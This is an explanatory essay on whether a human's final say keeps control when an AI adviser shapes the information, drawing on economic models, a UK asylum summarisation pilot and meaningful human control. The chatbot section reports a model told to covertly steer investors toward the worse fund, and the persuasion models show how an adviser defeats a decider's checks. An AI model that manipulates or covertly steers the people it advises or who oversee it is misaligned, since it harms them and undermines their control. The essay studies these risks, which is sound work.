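# Does keeping the final decision give humans control when an AI controls the information?

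## The right to decide and effective control over decisions

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means leaving a person in charge of decisions that an AI system helps to prepare. Laws and policies on oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, usually rely on that person having some form of final say. An AI system may gather, sort or summarise the material, and an official, doctor or officer then accepts or refuses the result. This arrangement determines who signs the decision but not how that person learns about the case. Someone who knows a case only through an AI system's account may have no grounds to refuse.

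In the British asylum system, for example, an official decides a claim using the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office, the interior ministry, tested a tool that uses a large language model (an AI system that produces text) to summarise the transcript. Officials could still read the full transcript, and they still decided whether to grant or refuse the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript. Technical specialists read every summary before use and withdrew 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search the transcript for its source.

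A review of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the tool, and none of the officials interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced them. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence. The pilot was small, the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, and an official who never read a passage cannot report how its omission from the summary affected her.

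### Formal and real authority

The official in this example holds a decision right, the recognised power to make or veto a decision, but this does not guarantee that she controls the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which set out a standard economic model of this difference, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They gave the example of company boards that follow their top executives, who in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose.

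In the model a principal (the decider) employs an agent (the adviser) to look for a project. There are at least three candidates, and beforehand they all look alike. Each side would suffer badly from at least one of them, so neither will pick blindly. Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The agent reports what he chooses to report, and the principal, who holds the decision right, picks a project or none. Her expected payoff is

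E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

B is the principal's gain from the project she would choose if she knew all the facts. E is the probability that she learns them, so the first term covers the cases in which she makes her own choice. The agent learns the facts with probability e, so (1 − E)·e is the probability that an informed agent brings a proposal to an uninformed principal. α (alpha), which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of B that she receives on average from the agent's favourite project. It measures how closely their interests agree. When α is 1, his favourite project serves her as well as her own, and when α is near 0, it brings her almost nothing. g(E) measures the time and effort she needs to be informed with probability E. If neither side learns anything, no project goes ahead and the payoff is zero.

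Suppose the principal is informed 10% of the time and the agent 90%. The principal always holds the right to decide, but in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases she approves the agent's proposal without information of her own, so he has real authority. In 10% of cases she knows the facts and chooses for herself, and in the remaining 9% neither is informed and nothing happens.

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without information of one's own that could lead to refusal, and in this model it is rational. An uninformed principal can refuse and get nothing, choose blindly and risk a disaster, or approve and get α·B on average. With the numbers above, a principal who refused everything she did not understand would earn 0.1·B before costs. One who rubber-stamps earns 0.829·B if α is 0.9, and still earns 0.181·B if α is only 0.1. But she would do better still with full knowledge. Over the 81% of cases,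 her loss from not having that knowledge is 0.081·B when α is 0.9 and 0.729·B, nine times as much, when the agent is badly aligned and α is 0.1.

Much of this depends on α staying above zero. Aghion and Tirole note that the principal is less helpless if some proposals would leave her worse off than no project. If she can verify what the agent tells her, she can withhold approval until he discloses facts that rule out the harmful project, so a bare veto then has some value.

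The principal's ignorance is also partly her own choice. An extra unit of probability of being informed is worth (1 − α·e)·B to her. If the agent is informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9), this is 0.19·B at α = 0.9 and 0.91·B at α = 0.1, so she has little reason to check a trusted, knowledgeable agent. α is given in the model, but an official with a new AI tool has to estimate it. If her estimate is too high, she will check too little and approve proposals she would otherwise have refused.

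### How deciders lose control

Aghion and Tirole trace the loss of real authority to several ordinary features of organisations. The most familiar is overload. A superior with many subordinates has to divide her attention, so she learns less about each one's work and approves more proposals that do not suit her. Urgency has a similar effect. In their model, the superior can start investigating only once the proposal arrives, and she loses a day's profit for each day she spends checking. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops checking, and if α is high enough she approves at once. Outside members of a thesis jury are in this position if they become involved only when they receive the finished thesis.

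Superiors also lose effective control when they cultivate a reputation for not interfering, when better performance pay for subordinates makes checking seem less necessary, and when several owners share the gains, so that each has less reason to investigate. Some of this loss benefits the firm, because human subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect less interference. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a firm does best with somewhat overloaded superiors.

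The bargain is different when the adviser is software, which needs no such encouragement. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an AI system that learns the facts without effort and a human who has to work for them, and asks whether people would "fall asleep at the wheel" as the AI improved. In the model, the human's effort does fall, even when he holds the decision right, because the AI's recommendation is an acceptable fallback. In the simplest version, suppose the AI's choice gives the human 90% of the benefit his own would. If the AI succeeds half the time, the human becomes informed with probability 0.55. If it succeeds nine times in ten, that probability drops to 0.19. Without the decision right, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.1, so holding it preserves only a little effort. Under some conditions in the model,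 an organisation would prefer a less reliable AI system in order to keep its staff attentive. These results are theoretical, and their size depends on the assumed cost of effort.

Automation bias, a different failure from rubber-stamping, is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. A rubber-stamping decider lacks such evidence, so better access to the facts is an obvious remedy, but it may do little for automation bias. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) propose a conceptual framework for research shared between people and AI in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*. They treat human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, they warn, approval risks becoming "ceremonial", especially under automation bias. They add that explanations and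 confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines.

Real authority is hard to measure from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates, but they caution that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect her to refuse. The count would also be low if the subordinates' proposals were good.

### Meaningful human control

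The economic model deals with whose preferred project goes ahead, whereas a doctrine called meaningful human control is mainly concerned with who should answer for the decision. It holds that humans must have real control over a system's consequential acts and remain answerable for them. The doctrine grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. The philosopher Wood (2026) credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign organisation Article 36, who in 2013 called on the British government to regulate such weapons, with a focus on human control over individual attacks. Writers on medicine and driverless cars later adopted the phrase, while United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable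 AI* that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical account of such control. They start by observing that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on contributes to the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. They then borrow from the theory of moral responsibility the idea that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Extending this idea from a single mind to people and machines together gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

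The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person answerable for its effects. The system's acts must be traceable to that person. Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. For example, nobody has both kinds of understanding if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do.

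Tracking is the condition that concerns the decider's information about the case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. The method used to find out whether children are at a target must lead the officer to believe they are present if they are, and absent if they are not. In the asylum case, suppose a claimant describes an arrest on page 38 of the transcript and the summary omits it. An official who relies on the summary would believe the same thing whether or not the claimant had mentioned an arrest, so her belief does not track the fact, even if her decision is right.

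Tracing concerns knowledge of the system more than knowledge of the case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. A summary without references to its source makes this check harder.

### Ways to control information

Zheng and colleagues draw on an older model that divides automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Having the final say protects a person's control over selecting the decision, but an adviser can shape the result well before then, in at least four ways.

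One way to influence a decision is to choose what is measured. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background. A person who saw only its labels would have learned whether there was snow in each photograph. Economists study a form of this power called Bayesian persuasion, in which an adviser designs a test before anyone knows the result.

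An adviser can also select which of the collected facts reach the decider, or replace the source with a summary. The two often go together. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, objects to the asylum tool, arguing that summarising a case always involves omission, simplification and selection. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, warns that the Home Office's tools may "filter out" crucial information. It adds that claimants do not see the output, so the people best placed to notice an omission cannot point it out.

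Whoever sets the options can influence a decision even when the decider knows every fact about each option. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a well-known philosophical case in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all the prisoners will die. Jim makes the choice, but the captain created the situation in which every choice is terrible. On the reading they cite, the responsibility traces back to the captain.

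These methods call for different remedies. An official can correct a selective or careless summary by going back to the transcript. The transcript will not help her if the interviewer never asked the question that mattered, and more detail about the listed options will not reveal one that the adviser left out.

### Four positions on the final say

Some hold that people with the final say remain in control because they can refuse. The British government's defence of the asylum tool comes close to this view. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the tool is only an aid and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

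Critics reply that having the final say gives humans little real control when an AI system supplies the evidence. They argue that whoever controls what the decider sees has the real authority, and that the human signature mainly determines who takes the blame.

A proposal between these is that the final say is real only if the decider has informational independence, the ability to learn relevant facts through a channel that the adviser neither designs nor filters. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, this means raising E without relying on the agent.

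Others look for control mainly in design and institutions, and less in the moment of approval. Wood argues that people can control even a weapon they can no longer call back if they have limited its targets and conditions of use beforehand, much as someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without watching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also emphasize design. Their proposals for automated driving include separate lanes that keep vehicles away from pedestrians and cyclists they cannot handle safely, and training that prepares drivers for the tasks the system leaves to them.

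## A prosecutor who designs the evidence and a judge who decides

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which a prosecutor designs the investigation and a judge decides whether to convict. The prosecutor must report everything he finds, and the judge is rational and knows that he wants convictions. He can still get her to convict twice as many defendants as are guilty.

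Before the investigation, the judge and the prosecutor both put the probability that a defendant is guilty at 0.3. This is their prior, and the judge's probability after seeing the evidence is her posterior. She wants to reach the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if her posterior is 0.5 or higher. Without evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

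The prosecutor has no say in the verdict, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The model represents these choices as a signal, a rule that sets how likely each possible report is in each state of the world. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of later work, describes how the prosecutor first chooses the signal and the judge sees his choice. The facts of the case then produce a report, and the judge reads it and decides.

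The model therefore assumes both commitment (the prosecutor is bound to his signal before he learns the facts) and a known signal (the judge knows the rule behind the report). American law gives some support to the assumption that the prosecutor reports everything. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the rest. Commitment and a known signal are both more doubtful assumptions for an AI adviser.

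### The prosecutor's best investigation

Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty and 700 are innocent. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would lead to 300 convictions. To get more, the prosecutor needs an investigation that also reports some innocent people as guilty, but not so many that the judge stops believing the reports.

Let y be the fraction of guilty defendants whom the investigation reports as guilty, and x the fraction of innocent defendants whom it reports as guilty. After such a report, the judge's posterior is

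0.3y / (0.3y + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x ≤ 0.3y, or x ≤ 3y/7. The conviction rate, 0.3y + 0.7x, is then at most 0.6y. It is highest, at 0.6, when y = 1 and x = 3/7.

The best investigation for the prosecutor therefore reports all 300 guilty defendants as guilty, along with 3/7 of the innocent ones, another 300 people. It might be a forensic test that always matches the guilty but also matches three in seven innocent people. The judge receives 600 reports of guilt, knows that half of them are wrong, and convicts every time. The other 400 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. In total, she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

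At a posterior of exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and by assumption she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption barely affects the result, because if the investigation wrongly reported 299 innocent people as guilty instead of 300, she would strictly prefer to convict.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is fairly general. When the decider takes the action the adviser likes least, she is certain it is right. If she had any doubt, he could have hidden some of the unfavourable cases among the favourable ones. When she does what he wants, she is usually barely willing, because if she were more convinced, he could have used the extra evidence to win more cases.

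### Why the judge's beliefs must average out

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, restricts the prosecutor in one way. The judge's posterior, averaged over all the reports she might receive, must equal her prior, so no investigation can make her more suspicious on average. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility. In the example, her posterior is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%, which averages to her prior of 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can design an investigation to produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, so this is the only restriction.

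The prosecutor gains because the judge already acquits when she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. A report that lowers her belief to 0 leaves the verdict unchanged, while one that raises it to 0.5 wins a conviction. An adviser can gain in this way if he has some information he would like to share and small changes in the decider's belief would not change her decision.

A graph with the judge's belief in guilt on the horizontal axis and the probability of conviction on the vertical axis gives the same answer. The graph stays at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. If an investigation leads her to one of two beliefs, the average conviction rate lies on the straight line between the corresponding points, directly above the prior. The concave closure gives the best rate the prosecutor can achieve at each prior. It is the lowest curve that never falls below the graph and never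 bends upward, like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here it rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Kamenica traces this method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while studying arms control for the American government.

### What the judge gains

With no investigation, the judge acquits all 1,000 defendants and is right about the 700 who are innocent. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 300 guilty people and correctly acquits 400 innocent people, so she is still right 70% of the time. Full information would have made her right every time. She learns for certain that 400 people are innocent, but she would have acquitted them anyway. Half of the other 600 are guilty, so she would be right about them just as often by tossing a coin.

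The prosecutor chooses the evidence so that the judge gains nothing by following it, whereas the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model gains something by approving a proposal.

On one reading, the prosecutor is in control. He can produce any conviction rate from zero to 60% by choosing the investigation, and the judge's right to refuse never stops him. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser can replace any signal with a recommendation that the decider will always follow. Aghion and Tirole's count of overruled proposals would therefore be zero whether the investigation revealed the whole truth or was the one the prosecutor liked best.

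On another reading, the judge has no grounds for complaint. She can always ignore the report and acquit, so if she is rational and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, she is on average no worse off than with no adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, they may not be fully rational. The judge's right to refuse is valuable in this sense, because without it the prosecutor could convict everyone.

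Both readings are correct, but the guarantee in the second covers only the judge's own measure of success. Without the prosecutor, all 300 of her mistakes are acquittals of guilty people, and with him, all 300 are convictions of innocent people. She regards these mistakes as equally bad, but the innocent defendants are much worse off. The guarantee also doesn't settle whether a verdict steered this way is really her own.

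### An independent test

The judge would gain nothing from reading the prosecutor's files, because the prosecutor already reports everything his investigation produced. *Bayesian persuasion*, an Association for Project Management article about AI-written briefings, advises that at least one person in every governance forum see the raw data as well as the AI system's summary. In the courtroom, however, the prosecutor has decided which data exist, so the judge needs a source that the prosecutor did not design.

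Suppose the judge has her own forensic test, which is right 80% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Its errors are unrelated to those of the prosecutor's investigation. The prosecutor knows how accurate the test is but must design his investigation before he knows its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain how to solve such problems but do not work through this example, so the figures below are a new calculation using their method.

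With only the test, the judge would convict after a positive result, when the probability of guilt is 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, and acquit after a negative one. She would convict 38% of defendants and be right 80% of the time.

Now add the prosecutor. Let m be the judge's belief after reading his report but before seeing the test result. A positive result raises her belief to

0.8m / (0.8m + 0.2(1 − m))

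which is at least 0.5 if m is at least 0.2. A negative result lowers it to

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8(1 − m))

which is at least 0.5 only if m is at least 0.8. So if m is below 0.2 she acquits whatever the test shows, and if it is 0.8 or more she convicts whatever the test shows. In between, she follows the test. The probability of conviction is then that of a positive result, 0.8m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.6m.

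The prosecutor's new graph therefore jumps from 0 to 0.32 at m = 0.2, climbs gradually to just below 0.68, and jumps to 1 at m = 0.8. A string pulled over it touches the graph at 0, at 0.2 and from 0.8 onward. The prior of 0.3 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so his best investigation leads the judge to one of these two beliefs before the test. For her beliefs to average 0.3, one case in six must end up at 0.8 and five in six at 0.2. The conviction rate is

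(5/6 × 0.32) + (1/6 × 1) = 0.433

In an example with 3,000 defendants, 900 are guilty. The prosecutor's investigation produces a strong report of guilt against 500 people, of whom 400 are guilty, and the judge convicts all 500. The weaker report covers the other 2,500, of whom 500 are guilty. The test is positive for 400 of these guilty people and 400 of the innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 800. In total she convicts 1,300 people, or 43.3% of the defendants. She is right about 800 of those she convicts and 1,600 of those she acquits, so 2,400 of her 3,000 verdicts, or 80%, are correct.

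The judge would have been exactly as accurate with the test alone. The test guarantees her 80% accuracy, up from 70% without it, but the prosecutor's investigation again adds nothing to her accuracy, although it could have revealed the whole truth. In this example, the prosecutor gets all the benefit of his investigation, which raises the conviction rate from 38% to 43.3%.

The floor is general, because the judge can always ignore the prosecutor and rely on her test. But he does not always keep the rest, as the same calculation shows for tests of different accuracy:

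| Accuracy of the judge's test | Judge right with the test alone | Judge right with the test and the prosecutor's report | Conviction rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 43.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 38.5% |

A test that is right 60% of the time forces the prosecutor to give the judge better evidence, although by itself it is useless, because she would think guilt less likely than innocence even after a positive result. To make sure that she convicts after a negative result, he has to raise her belief that the defendant is guilty to 0.6 before the test, instead of 0.5. Out of 1,000 defendants, his investigation can then report only 200 innocent people as guilty, down from 300, and she is right 80% of the time.

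Once the test is more than about 71% accurate, the prosecutor gets more convictions by keeping the judge's belief in most defendants' guilt just high enough for a positive result to convict them than by guarding against every negative result. He then benefits from the test's false positives, which is why the judge does worse with an 80% test than with a 70% one. A more accurate independent source can leave the decider worse off once the adviser has adapted to it. Kamenica describes a similar result by Ludmila Matyskova, who studied deciders who can pay for more information after hearing from the adviser. This option never benefits the adviser, but it can help or harm the decider.

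### An adviser who does not know the decider's source

These calculations assume that the prosecutor knows how accurate the judge's test is. If he does not, his original investigation becomes risky. It left 600 people at exactly even odds, 300 guilty and 300 innocent. Suppose a witness he did not expect can prove the guilt of one of them. Among the other 599, 299 are guilty, so the probability of guilt falls just below 0.5 and the judge acquits them all, leaving the prosecutor with one conviction instead of 600.

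If the prosecutor had revealed the whole truth, he would have got 300 convictions no matter what else the judge learned. In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Hu and Weng (2018) prove more generally that full disclosure is optimal when an adviser knows nothing about the decider's private information and judges each plan by its worst outcome. An adviser who is willing to gamble, or who has a good idea of what the decider might know, could still prefer to hold something back.

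The prosecutor may also be able to learn how informative the judge's private information is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies an adviser who faces the same kind of decision many times, such as an online marketplace whose customers also consult an independent review site. The marketplace sees the quality of each product and whether the customer buys it, but never the reviews. Vurankaya and Topcu show that the marketplace can still work out how informative the reviews are by varying the strength of its own evidence and watching what customers do.

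The prosecutor would try reports of different strengths. When a report puts the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty below 0.2, she never convicts. Between 0.2 and 0.8, she convicts 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, and above 0.8 she convicts everyone. He can work out how accurate her test is from these jumps, then design his investigation around it.

Vurankaya and Topcu prove that the adviser's total loss from starting out ignorant grows roughly in line with T^(3/4), where T is the number of decisions. His average loss per decision therefore shrinks, but halving the guaranteed limit on it takes about 16 times as many decisions. The result requires that he learn the true state in every case and that the decider's source stay the same. An AI system that advised on thousands of similar cases might have enough decisions to learn from, but it would often lack reliable information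 about which were right. The result also wouldn't cover a decider who changed her checks from time to time.

### When the adviser's interests are closer to the decider's

So far the prosecutor has cared only about convictions. Suppose instead that he gets 1 for any conviction and ρ (rho) for any correct verdict, so that a higher ρ brings his interests closer to the judge's. Convicting an innocent person is then worth 1 to him, and acquitting that person is worth ρ. As long as ρ is below 1, he still prefers the conviction, so he chooses the same investigation as before and the judge is still right 70% of the time. Once ρ is above 1, he reveals everything and she is always right. In Aghion and Tirole's model the decider's loss shrinks steadily as interests converge, but here it stays the same until ρ reaches 1 and then disappears.

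The independent test makes partial agreement more useful. When the test is 80% accurate and ρ = 0.5, the prosecutor does best by bringing the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty to either 0 or 0.8. Out of 1,000 defendants, he reports all 300 guilty people and 75 innocent people as guilty, and the judge is right 92.5% of the time. With the same prosecutor and no test, she would be right 70% of the time.

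Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar threshold in an example about lobbying. A politician wants to choose the best policy for society, and a lobbying group can commission a study to influence her. The group's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy, which has weight α, and a fixed target of its own. The group does best to commission a fully revealing study if α is above one half, and no study if α is below one half. The distance between its target and what is good for society doesn't affect this choice, because the group suffers from that distance whatever the study finds. An adviser with an extreme agenda may therefore be fully informative if what it wants depends strongly enough on the facts.

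An adviser may also tell a decider less when their interests are closer, because she needs less persuading. If the judge moves closer to the prosecutor and convicts whenever the probability of guilt after hearing his report is at least 0.4, he can report 450 innocent people as guilty along with the 300 guilty ones. She will then convict 75% of defendants, on weaker evidence than before. If she required only 0.3, she would convict everyone without any evidence, and he would have no reason to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that closer alignment can make the adviser's best signal either more or less informative.

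Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, work out which kinds of alignment lead to more disclosure. An adviser in their model cannot lie, but his goodwill still does not guarantee candour. In one application, a seller wants a customer to buy but does not know how good her alternatives are. If he comes to care about her welfare as well, and values each extra unit of it at least as much as the last, he tells her at least as much as before, provided that customers' alternatives cluster around a single typical value. If he cares about her mainly when she is doing badly, he may tell her less. Information can bring bad news as well as good, so it makes her prospects more uneven, and he dislikes the bad outcomes more than he values the good ones.

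### Deciding in advance when to refuse

The judge could also do better without any new source of information if she could commit to a rule before the prosecutor designs his investigation. If she commits to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, he can include no more than 33 innocent people among the 333 he reports as guilty, and she is right in 967 cases out of 1,000. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a decider who can commit fully can force full disclosure by promising to take the action the adviser likes least unless she is certain.

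The promise would be hard for the judge to keep. If the prosecutor presented her with a 0.6 probability of guilt, she would be more likely to be right by convicting than by acquitting, so she would be tempted to break her own rule. A legal standard of proof might hold her to it, but a right to refuse that she exercises case by case does not.

A limit on how often the judge may convict can have a similar effect. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) illustrates this with a professor who praises two former students equally until the hiring committee tells him it can interview only one. He then admits that one is a bit stronger, because he wanted both interviewed but prefers the better candidate if only one can be. The paper shows that, when there are two possible states and the adviser's interests partly match the decider's in this way, a tighter limit on how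 often she can take his preferred action never makes her worse off. If the judge could convict at most 400 of the 1,000 defendants, a prosecutor who slightly preferred to convict the guilty would have her convict 300 guilty people and 100 innocent ones. The judge would be right 90% of the time, compared with 70% without the limit.

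## A chatbot that recommends the worse investment

The judge in the courtroom model knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, so on average she does no worse than she would alone. People who take advice from a chatbot rarely know what instructions it follows. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment on this situation. Investors chose between two index funds, one of which was better whatever the market did. Access to a chatbot told to promote the better fund raised the share of investors who chose that fund by more than 20 percentage points, while access to one told to promote the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

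The investors made the final choice themselves, with all the relevant facts in front of them. Each received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and first decided how much of it, x, to invest every period. Only then did the funds' exact fees appear. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. With a fee of c on each payment and a fraction f taken at the end, the investor receives

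(x − c)(1 − f)·G

G depends only on the movements of the index, so it is the same for both funds. Someone who invests 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 times G from fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 times G from fund B, so B is better however the index moves. For someone who invests 45 units, A is better (39.1 against 37.8). B becomes the better fund above about 67 units. The calculation is short, but only 63.7% of investors without advice chose the better fund, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

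Greubel and colleagues recruited 4,198 people in April and May 2026 and kept 3,700 in the final sample, including 2,300 investors. Of the investors, 300 had no advice, 600 consulted a chatbot presented as a neutral AI adviser, and 600 consulted the same chatbot presented as their bank's. Another 600 consulted a fellow participant, and 200 someone who reported working as a financial adviser. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and promoted a randomly chosen fund. Its instructions were to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards that fund and never to mention that it was committed to one. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund assigned to them.

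| Adviser | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot clearly had more influence than the lay advisers, both when recommending the better fund and when recommending the worse one. Its lead over the professional advisers is less certain because that group was small and the difference for the worse fund was not statistically significant.

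Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make them more sceptical, but found no significant difference between the two chatbots. The investors did not know which fund earned the bonus, so even if they doubted the chatbot's advice, they could not tell in which direction to correct for it. A more specific warning might work better, but in an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, cited by Greubel and colleagues, labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on shoppers.

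The chatbot's advice also swayed people who tended to choose well on their own. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when the chatbot promoted the other one. Some of those who chose correctly without advice may have just looked for the lower percentage fee, which happened to be the right choice for this group.

The stakes were low. Someone who invested all 100 units lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse fund, out of roughly £2.50. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, participants had little to gain from becoming informed. People might check more carefully before investing their pensions, although the calculations would also be harder.

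The experiment casts some doubt on the proposal that people control a decision if they have access to the raw data. The investors could see every fee, but the chatbot influenced what they thought the fees meant. Access to information independent of the chatbot would have helped only those with the time and skill to use it.

### What made the advice persuasive

The transcripts rule out some simple explanations. Most investors sent only one message, and those with a chatbot sent no more than those with a human adviser. The chatbot and the human advisers made clear recommendations at similar rates. Both argued mostly about fees, the chatbot in 91% of conversations and the humans in 81%. Differences in the types of argument or in measured features of the language, such as how analytical or positive it was, did not explain the chatbot's advantage.

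Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. After adjusting for these scores, the chatbot's lead in success rates fell from 12.2 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 2.2, but it was 6.3 points when the analysis also included the language measures. The chatbot thus seems to have argued better, but the scores don't identify what made its arguments better. GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbot's advice, so it may have favored its own writing, though ratings by an Anthropic model gave similar results.

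Experiments on political opinion suggest that the amount of information a chatbot gives affects how persuasive it is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

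*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at persuasion over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AIs wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

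This explanation doesn't fit the investment chatbot very well. Its instructions limited each reply to three short sentences, so it could not have overwhelmed investors with facts. When the question is as narrow as comparing two fees, a short, confident answer may be enough to persuade people. The chatbot's advice was somewhat longer than the human advisers', but length was one of the language measures that did not explain its advantage.

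The AI systems' political effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. But for a single decision, such as a verdict or an investment, the adviser's influence only has to last until the person decides.

### Is the adviser's rule fixed in advance?

Bayesian persuasion requires an adviser who is committed to a signal, and a language model may meet this requirement. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay the same until the company changes them. For each prompt, the model gives every possible reply some probability, which is very close to the definition of a signal.

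A signal may involve chance, so the chatbot's replies can be random and still count as one. The prosecutor's best test, for example, also matches three in seven innocent people. But because the replies vary, a single reply is little evidence of the rule behind them. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a study of AI advice to companies, Park (2026) sampled 50 valid replies to each prompt to estimate how likely each recommendation was.

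Companies update their models, sometimes under the same name, so measurements of one version may not hold for the next. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The newer version moved opinion by 3.5 points more, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.

Instructions are even easier to change. In the investment experiment, replacing one letter in a hidden prompt switched the chatbot from promoting fund A to promoting fund B. A bank could do the same after learning which fund paid it more that week. Keeping the model's weights fixed wouldn't prevent this, because the bank could still write a new prompt for each customer.

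Publicity and reputation can also make an adviser stick to a rule. Kamenica gives the example of a school whose grading policy is public, and cites work showing that an adviser who deals with many decision-makers in turn may keep to its rule to protect its reputation. Banks and AI companies have reputations to lose, but clients can't punish bad advice they don't notice. On a five-point scale, investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger an audit, but a gap this small would be hard to see in an individual case.

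### Can the adviser misreport?

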